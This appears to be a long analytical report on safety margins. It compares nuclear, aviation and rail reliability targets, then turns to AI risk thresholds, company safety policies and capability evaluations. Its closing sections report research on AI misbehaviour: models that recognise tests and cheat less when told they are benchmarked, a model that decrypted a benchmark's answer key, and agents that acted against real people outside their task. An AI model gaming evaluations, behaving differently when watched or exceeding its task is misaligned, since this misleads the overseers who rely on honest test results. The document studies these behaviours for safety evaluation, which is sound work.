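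A review of the plant's whole safety case then found that the software could be allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, partly because the reactor also had a secondary protection system. That system used simple hardware and no software, so a stronger reliability claim for it was easier to defend. The regulator accepted the one-in-1,000 figure because of the quality of the development work and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers ran a large set of realistic simulated emergencies only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported the figure with high confidence.

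If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the secondary fails once in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million demands, which ONR gives as the overall requirement. But if just 1% of the primary system's failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary, both would fail together once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Using simple hardware for the secondary system rules out a shared software error, but the two systems could still share other causes of failure, such as a mistaken view of what the reactor needs in an emergency. The secondary system also covers fewer kinds of fault, so the two failure rates can be multiplied only for faults that both systems can handle.

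The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects a simple hardware backup when a computer-based system would need a failure probability below one in 10,000 to prevent a large release of radioactive material. ONR may accept two different computer-based systems after a special review, but it considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second version of the software reduces the failure probability by little more than a factor of ten.

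The weakness of the Sizewell decision is that nobody specified how sure the assessors had to be of the one-in-1,000 figure. Bishop and colleagues found no clear record of that requirement, or of how sure the assessors were. Their work on claims and doubt shows that this omission can matter more than the figure itself. In the study group's later discussions, someone proposed that assessors should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", but the industry had not adopted this rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper.

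### Defence in depth

The secondary protection system at Sizewell is one example of *defence in depth*, the practice of providing several independent barriers so that a single mistake does not lead to disaster. ONR's draft describes five levels for nuclear plants:

- Conservative design and good maintenance prevent faults.
- Controls and alarms catch abnormal operation before it becomes dangerous.
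- Safety systems deal with the faults that designers planned for.
- Further equipment and procedures limit accidents that are worse than the design allowed for.
- Emergency plans protect people if radioactive material escapes.

If an analyst badly underestimates how often one level of protection fails, the next level has to act more often than expected, but a catastrophe does not follow at once. This works only if no single event, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, can defeat several levels.

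Engineers can apply this approach without giving each failure a probability. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues described such rules in France, Belgium and Germany. For each fault on a list, designers had to assume that the worst possible single failure in the safety systems happened as well, and show that any release of radioactive material would stay within the limit for that kind of fault. More frequent faults had stricter limits, so likelihood still mattered, but the result did not depend on an exact figure.

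British nuclear inspectors use probabilities to decide how many defences a plant needs. The table summarises what the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects of the safety systems that protect against a given fault.

| Required chance that the safety systems fail together | What ONR expects |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or higher, for very rare faults | One good-quality system |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | At least two systems, so that no single failure disables the protection |
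| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Diverse systems, a detailed study of common causes, and no reliance on software alone |
| Below 1 in a million | More diverse systems and stricter analysis, or preferably a design that does not need such reliability |

As the required probability falls, the operator has to provide more safety systems, of different kinds, as well as a lower calculated probability. The operator then has more equipment to buy, test and maintain, and each added system can introduce new hazards, for instance by operating at the wrong moment.

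Designers can also make a system *fail-safe*, so that it goes into a safe state when it breaks. In the early 1980s, Canadian CANDU reactors began using computers to determine when to shut down. Over 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure made an unnecessary shutdown more likely, and none could have prevented a necessary one. In the conventional parts of the same system, about a quarter of failures were potentially dangerous. The computers failed safely largely because they constantly checked themselves for faults.

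### Rules for the work in aviation

An aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on, so its control software has to keep working. Littlewood and colleagues explain how regulators arrived at the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours for each critical system. Airliners had about one accident per million hours, and regulators wanted system failures to cause no more than a tenth of these. They divided that allowance, one accident per ten million hours, among roughly 100 critical systems. The limit is therefore a share of an overall target, not an estimate of what engineers could achieve or prove.

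For software, aviation regulators rely on a required process instead. The standard in use in 1998, DO-178B, had more than 60 objectives, with the strictest requirements for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Developers had to plan and review their work, control every change, and trace each requirement through the design and code to the tests. The US regulator treated faults it found as signs of a weak process, and expected the company to fix the process as well as the code.

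The regulator did not have enough staff to check all this, so it approved engineers inside the manufacturers to do much of the checking and report to it directly. The study group thought these engineers' detailed knowledge of each project outweighed their lack of an outsider's view. It also warned that their loyalties could be divided. This risk received much more attention after the two 737 MAX crashes, when congressional investigators criticised the delegation of safety checks to Boeing employees.

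Boeing considered having separate teams write different versions of the 777's flight control software, which had about 250,000 lines of code, but decided that the extra complexity might outweigh the benefit. Instead, it used one version on three kinds of processor, each with its own compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions. Engineers found about ten errors in each compiler, and none appeared in more than one. Using different compilers protected against these errors, but not against a mistake in the shared code.

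Engineers cannot tell from a required process how large the safety margin is. As of 1998, there was no independent evidence that the standard's objectives were necessary or sufficient for safe software, so the main support for the approach is the safety record described earlier.

### Target failure rates across industries

The next table compares targets from several industries. The aviation and rail figures date from the 1990s, except for the last rail figure, which Bishop and colleagues cite. The building target is the European standard mentioned earlier.

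| Industry | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Structural failure | 1 in 14,000 over 50 years |
| Nuclear | Sizewell B's computer-based protection fails | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Nuclear | Both Sizewell B protection systems fail | 1 in 10 million demands |
| Nuclear | Accident at a UK site that kills 100 or more people | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Aviation | System failures cause a catastrophe | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour |
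| Aviation | One critical system causes a catastrophe | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Rail | One element of a signalling system fails | 1 in 100 billion per hour |
| Rail | Some signalling systems fail | 1 in a trillion per hour |

These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different events and units of exposure. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, one failure in 1,000 demands means one failure in 1,000 years, or about one in nine million hours. The aviation target for a single system is then about 100 times stricter than that, and the rail target for a single signalling element about 10,000 times stricter.

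This does not make trains 10,000 times safer than reactors, because the reactor has a second protection system, whereas the rail targets seem to have come from a calculation that largely ignored what might prevent an accident after a signalling failure. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that this is why the rail targets are so low. Under the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100 billion hours with 95% confidence would take about 34 million years of failure-free operation. A testable target of one in 1,000, together with a separate backup, may protect people better than a much lower target that nobody can check.

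### When cautious assumptions pile up

Engineers who doubt an estimate often choose a cautious value for every uncertain input. Critics object that these choices together hide the best estimate and lead people to spend money on the wrong dangers. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made this case against US environmental regulation in 1986, in *The Perils of Prudence*.

Suppose a risk is the product of five independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution and a 95th percentile three times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for all five gets a result 243 times the median risk, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 12 times the median. The chance that the analyst's result is too low is about one in 8,500, not the 5% the analyst may believe.

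Using cautious values for every input can also reverse priorities. For example, one danger might have a median risk of one in 10,000 and one uncertain input, while another has a median risk of one in 100,000 and five uncertain inputs. With cautious values, the second danger appears eight times as risky as the first. But the first has about four times the mean risk of the second, so a regulator who relied on the cautious figures would mistakenly give the second priority.

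Nuclear regulators reply that cautious and best-estimate analyses serve different purposes. ONR requires a cautious analysis to check that the defences can withstand the faults they are designed for, and a best-estimate analysis to show where the plant's risk comes from. For the best-estimate analysis, engineers may use the failure probability that tests support with 50% confidence instead of 99%. Supporting a failure probability of one in 10,000 then takes about 7,000 tests without a failure, instead of 46,000. ONR's 2026 draft also suggests checking whether several cautious assumptions together make an analysis excessively cautious.

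Keeping both analyses resolves the complaint about priorities if people set priorities using the best estimates. The cautious analysis can still lead them to add protection that costs more than it is worth. How excessive the caution is depends on whether the errors in the inputs are independent. If one mistake made all five inputs in the example too low, the 95th percentile of the product would be 243 times the median, and the cautious calculation would be right.

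## Margins in risk thresholds for frontier AI

Regulators of reactors and aircraft can compare a risk estimate with a numerical limit, but AI companies mostly have no such limit. They usually decide whether to release a model by checking whether it has reached a dangerous level of ability, so it is less obvious where a safety margin belongs.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts then trace the steps from a model's capabilities to that harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, which becomes the capability threshold. A company whose model reaches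 that level has to add safeguards that bring the estimated risk back below the risk threshold.

Koessler and colleagues prefer this indirect route because companies can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate harm. Harm is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve.

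A capability threshold derived from a risk limit still depends on an uncertain risk estimate. Suppose analysts estimate that the yearly risk grows tenfold with every ten points on some test and reaches the limit at a score of 80. If their estimate could be ten times too low, the capability threshold should be 70, and if it could be a hundred times too low, 60. Even if the company can measure the score precisely, the choice between 60 and 80 depends entirely on how wrong the risk estimate could be.

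People also disagree about the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. This 100,000-fold range is wider than most of the margins discussed so far.

A regulator can make risk limits smaller by dividing one limit among several hazards. US rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which allowed about the same total risk. If an AI regulator split one limit equally among ten kinds of attack, analysts would have to justify risk estimates ten times smaller, even though the total risk allowed would be the same.

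Koessler and colleagues recommend creating a "margin of safety" by lowering the risk limit, and lowering it further for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear rules also set lower limits for deadlier accidents. An accident that kills ten people may have a probability of at most one in 100,000 per year, and every tenfold increase in deaths lowers the limit a hundredfold. For 1,000 deaths the limit is one in a billion. Extended to a million deaths, the rule would set a limit of one in a quadrillion, and no test or argument could plausibly show that a system met it.

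The Dutch rule reflects an aversion to large disasters, whereas the margins in earlier sections allow for errors in the estimate. The two are connected because a lower limit requires analysts to estimate smaller probabilities, and those estimates are usually the least reliable. But a regulator who has already lowered the limit to allow for errors should not demand a second margin for the same errors.

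A numerical limit may also tempt companies to produce estimates that fall just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. Using separate assessors makes it harder for any one of them to aim for a convenient total. But someone then has to multiply their answers, and the product may be far too low if the same attackers tend to succeed at every stage.

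### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's *systemic risks* are acceptable. These are the large-scale risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Measure 4.1, companies must divide each systemic risk into tiers defined by what a model can do, though they may also use estimates of harm. At least one tier must be beyond the company's current model. The company must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

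The margin has to cover changes in the risk, failures of safeguards, and errors in the assessment. The Code's examples of assessment errors are *under-elicitation*, where tests fail to bring out all that a model can do, and inaccuracy in similar past assessments.

Past accuracy is the most useful of these for choosing the size of a margin. If a company had repeatedly underestimated its models' risks by a factor of ten, it would have good evidence for a margin of at least ten. But few AI risk estimates have been tested against events, so for now companies can mostly check only their forecasts of what models can do.

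The AI Office leaves the size of the margin open and gives no rule for very small estimates. A company that reports a risk of one in a billion does not have to show a wider margin than one that reports a risk of one in 100, unless the requirement that a margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk" implies it. The Code also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, and a numerical margin, such as a factor of ten, cannot be applied to a rating. A company that uses ratings could still keep a margin by applying the safeguards for the next tier early, but the Code does not require this.

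Under the Code, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with the margin included. It must send the AI Office a report that justifies this finding, gives details of the margins, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. The AI Office can therefore see what margins companies use, but the public may see only a summary.

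Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Code sets no numerical margin, the Commission would have to argue that a company's margin was inappropriate, which is harder than showing that it fell below a required number.

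### What companies have adopted

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve company policies published by late 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting a release in nine.

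Few of these policies make clear how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score indicates. But outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps a margin below its limit if it has not stated the limit. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies often omit the margins that the EU's Code requires.

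The leading companies approach the problem differently, as their thresholds for cyberattacks show. The table paraphrases the policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, but uses Anthropic's newer July version.

| Company and date of policy | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold for cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
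| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a limit on risk because it is based on expected harm, which combines probability and severity, but the policy does not quantify "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

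Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Once a model passes a threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For the lower weapons threshold, the argument should be that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly".

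Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow those recommendations alone because careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A safety margin offers little protection if a company may exceed the limit whenever its competitors do.

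Many companies also measure *marginal risk*, the risk that their model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model makes a catastrophe 10% more likely than the last, and every developer considers such a small increase acceptable. After ten models, the risk is 2.6 times as high. A generous margin on each increase would slow this growth but would not cap the total. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by requiring its reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

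### Two risk reports

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some unpublished material. It had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. This is an example of experts doubting the argument behind a company's low estimate, though it does not mean that the risk was high.

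According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's next report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and therefore revised its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It also became less confident about automated research, because models now do too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

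The classifier gap is the kind of error that the Code's margin should cover, since a safeguard had not worked as the company believed. But nobody can tell whether the margin was large enough, because the published ratings are not stated as probabilities. A tenfold margin would have covered the change in the misalignment rating if "low" means ten times the risk of "very low", but not if it means a hundred times.

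### How large a catastrophe

A risk threshold has to specify both the events it covers and their maximum probability. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models, both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a severity but no maximum probability.

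Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse events than California does, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and deals with California's definition in a separate compliance framework. A company could therefore truthfully call its model's catastrophic risk very low in one document and substantial in another.

A safety margin that is generous for one AI risk may be far too small for a less probable one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's answers implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That estimate could be too low by a factor of about six at most, because no probability exceeds 100%. The same survey's estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow, and it could be too low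 by a much larger factor.

Under SB 53, a company must publish a safety framework and faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law may discourage companies from stating a numerical margin, because a published factor of 100 gives the state something definite to enforce and a promise of an "appropriate" margin does not.

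### Turning thresholds into numbers

Anterola and colleagues want every company to meet the same minimum standards, measured the same way so that outsiders can check. For misuse, they would estimate the additional harm AI is expected to cause each year and multiply it by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is one for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, below one when access is restricted, and possibly above one when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

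The factor by which a safeguard is assumed to reduce expected harm is a natural place for a margin. If a company claims that restricted access cuts expected harm to a tenth, and attackers get around the restrictions, the harm could be ten times the estimate. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest for these factors. They chose all such values themselves for illustration, and do not intend the results to be used to decide whether a company releases a model.

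The method works best for cybercrime, where there is already a lot of harm to measure. Worldwide damage without AI is estimated at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The top of the range is only twice the central figure, so a margin of two would cover most of the uncertainty about that input. Choosing the wrong data would cause a larger error. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, and an analyst who treated that as the global total would produce an estimate about 30 times too low.

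Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological attacks. The method therefore gives a figure where harm is common and fairly well measured, but not where harm is less likely and could be much greater. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving instead of estimating harm.

Even good estimates for each kind of attack would not give the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies rarely explain how to combine separate risks into an overall decision. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 per year and a model poses ten independent risks of one in 20,000 each. Each risk is below the limit by a margin of a factor of two, but together they come to about one in 2,000, five times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. They contrast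 AI with aviation, where the regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### When a hundredfold margin is too small

Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly probability of catastrophe of at most one in 10,000, and a developer estimates one in a million. British nuclear rules use the same numbers as the boundaries of "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" risk. Operators whose risk lies between them must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By its own estimate, the developer has a hundredfold margin and would not have even that duty under the British rules.

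Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if it does. By the formula for argument failure, the possibility of a flaw contributes 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000. The overall probability is therefore about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's estimate and five times the limit.

If the developer improved the calculation and reported one in a billion, the overall probability would hardly change. To meet the limit, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to just under 1%, or show that the yearly chance of catastrophe would be below 0.2% even if the argument were flawed.

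The next table keeps the doubt the same and varies the limit.

| Limit per year | Highest estimate that passes | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 36,100 | 19 |
| 1 in 1,990 | 1 in 378,100 | 190 |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | None | No margin is large enough |

With a limit of one in 100, the regulator needs no extra margin for argument failure. The margin rises from about two at a limit of one in 1,000 to 190 at one in 1,990. Below one in 2,000, even an estimate of zero would fail, so a larger margin solves the problem only over a narrow range of limits.

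The result depends on two assumed figures. A 5% chance that an argument about AI has a serious flaw does not seem too high, given METR's criticism of one such argument, though one disputed case cannot establish a rate. The 1% figure is harder to defend. One way to choose it is to ask what people would believe without the developer's argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. Spread evenly over four years, these are about 0.25% and 0.02% a year.

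The overall probability is about one in 7,900 with the first figure, slightly over the limit, and about one in 91,000 with the second, well under it. The experts were considering AI from all developers, so the chance for any one model should be lower, but it should be higher if the limit also covers smaller catastrophes. The developer's estimate is the same in all these calculations, so the regulator's decision depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which risk reports seldom discuss.

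### Big bang, low bar

For harms as severe as human extinction, the philosopher Huw Price proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger has to consider how likely they are to be wrong, and whether that probability is low enough given the stakes.

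Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk. It is unclear what would correspond to a flight for AI. If it were a year, the limit would be far stricter than the one in the worked example. If it were a single message to a chatbot, the limit would allow 250 catastrophes a day, because ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. The figure is useful for showing that the limit should be very low, but a regulator would have to specify the period or decision it applies to.

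The principle faces an objection called *Pascal's mugging*. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make the offer look worthwhile. Similarly, if tiny probabilities of disaster always matter, people could stop almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster.

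Price accepts that this point is reasonable, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks it is not relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The 2026 survey supports this view, since even its lower figure of 0.08% by 2030 is about 2,000 times Price's limit if that limit applies to each year.

This is a good reply to people who would ignore the danger altogether, but it is weaker against a company with evidence that its own model is safe, because a survey about AI in general does not show that a particular model with particular safeguards is dangerous. The objection would also return if safety research succeeded and informed estimates fell to one in a billion. A regulator would then need some reason to think a catastrophe plausible if the safety argument failed, beyond nobody having ruled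 it out.

Price's principle and the case for growing margins apply at different points in a decision. If the best available estimate is above the limit, the regulator can reject the system without considering a margin. Margins matter once a developer reports an estimate below the limit, and they should grow if smaller estimates come from longer chains of assumptions. For ordinary cybercrime, where analysts can compare their estimates with yearly losses, a fixed margin may be enough.

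Even a growing margin may not help when the risk is extinction. If the yearly limit is one in ten million and the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the safety argument fails, the chance of a serious flaw in that argument would have to be below one in 100,000. No AI developer has shown that its safety argument is close to that reliable. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to demand independent evidence that catastrophe is unlikely even if the main argument is wrong, or protection that still works when the estimate is mistaken.

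## Margins in capability evaluations

Under a capability threshold, a safety margin is a distance below a dangerous level of ability, not a factor applied to a probability. In an earlier example, analysts expected the yearly risk to reach the limit when a model scored 80 on a test. A developer who adds safeguards at a score of 60 has a margin of 20 points, which has to cover every way the score could understate what the model can do for an attacker.

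### From a score to a risk

A developer has to make several inferences to estimate risk from a test score. It uses results on a limited set of tasks to judge how the model would do on similar tasks, and its own testers' results to judge what attackers could get the model to do. It then has to estimate how many people would try to use the model for an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

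The first of these steps can be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what result would have changed the decision. Unless that result is stated, outsiders cannot measure how far below it the model falls, just as they cannot measure a margin below an unstated risk limit.

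### Under-elicitation

A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools, and its time limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that this makes misuse hard to anticipate. If attackers make better choices than the testers did, the model will be more dangerous than its score suggests. Recent experiments show that such under-elicitation can be large.

In 2025, Boyi Wei and colleagues improved an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over its initial level, using only eight hours of computing on one high-end chip. In March 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar result for simulated attacks on computer networks. Models got up to 59% further when they could process 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million. This took no special skill, and the researchers saw no sign that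 the gains were levelling off. If a 59% gain applied to the test in the example, a model that scored 50 with the smaller budget would score almost 80 with the larger one, using up nearly all of a 30-point margin.

Testers also need to give a model the tools an attacker would have, which can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access for this reason. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its testing. The new controls make testing safer but may widen the gap between what a model can do in a test and what it can do for an attacker.

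### Twenty attempts without a success

Suppose a model fails a simulated attack in all 20 attempts. The calculation used for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on its success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 20 attempts more than a third of the time, but an attacker who used it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The bound applies only to that model, with those instructions and tools, on that date, and only to that simulated attack. If the model fails because of an obstacle that few real networks have, it would probably fail another 2,000 times in the simulation and still succeed elsewhere. Testers therefore need many different tasks as well as many attempts.

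Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed it.

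### Tests that are easier or harder than real attacks

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have come across the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original test greatly overstated how well the model would do against recent flaws. It also could not measure further improvement, since the model already had the maximum score.

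AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
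|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both models succeeded in every run, but with so few runs, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, sampling error could not plausibly make either model look harmless on this network.

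A real attack might be harder than AISI's test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Defenders could make a large difference. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model scored 52% at evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluations used different targets, so both may be right, but a developer who had seen only Irregular's would have thought the safety margin was larger.

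A developer who wants to show that a model is safe can build in a margin by making the test easier than a real attack, for example by removing the defenders or giving the model initial access to the target. A model that fails the easier test will probably fail against a real target too, so the failure is good evidence of safety. The test's lack of realism is more of a problem if the model succeeds, because it may still fail against a real target.

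### Models that recognise a test

AISI uses *evaluation awareness* to mean that a model recognises it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

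A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests to find cases where it did act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can work out how large a safety margin the awareness calls for.

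*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models were given a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 responded to a safety test as it did to the added line, the test would understate its rate of cheating about fivefold. The researcher calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

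Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied handling warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but right and wrong descriptions of what the test was measuring moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for models that often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly.

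These experiments concern how models choose to behave, but awareness can also distort measurements of what they can do. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. This raised its score on a web search test, though it also revealed abilities the test was not meant to measure.

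Because the error can go either way, a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed number of points. It has to compare a model's behavior in tests and in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, and repeat the comparison for new models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the level in American models within a few months. Counting how often models mention a test is not enough to measure this awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked.

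### Deliberate underperformance

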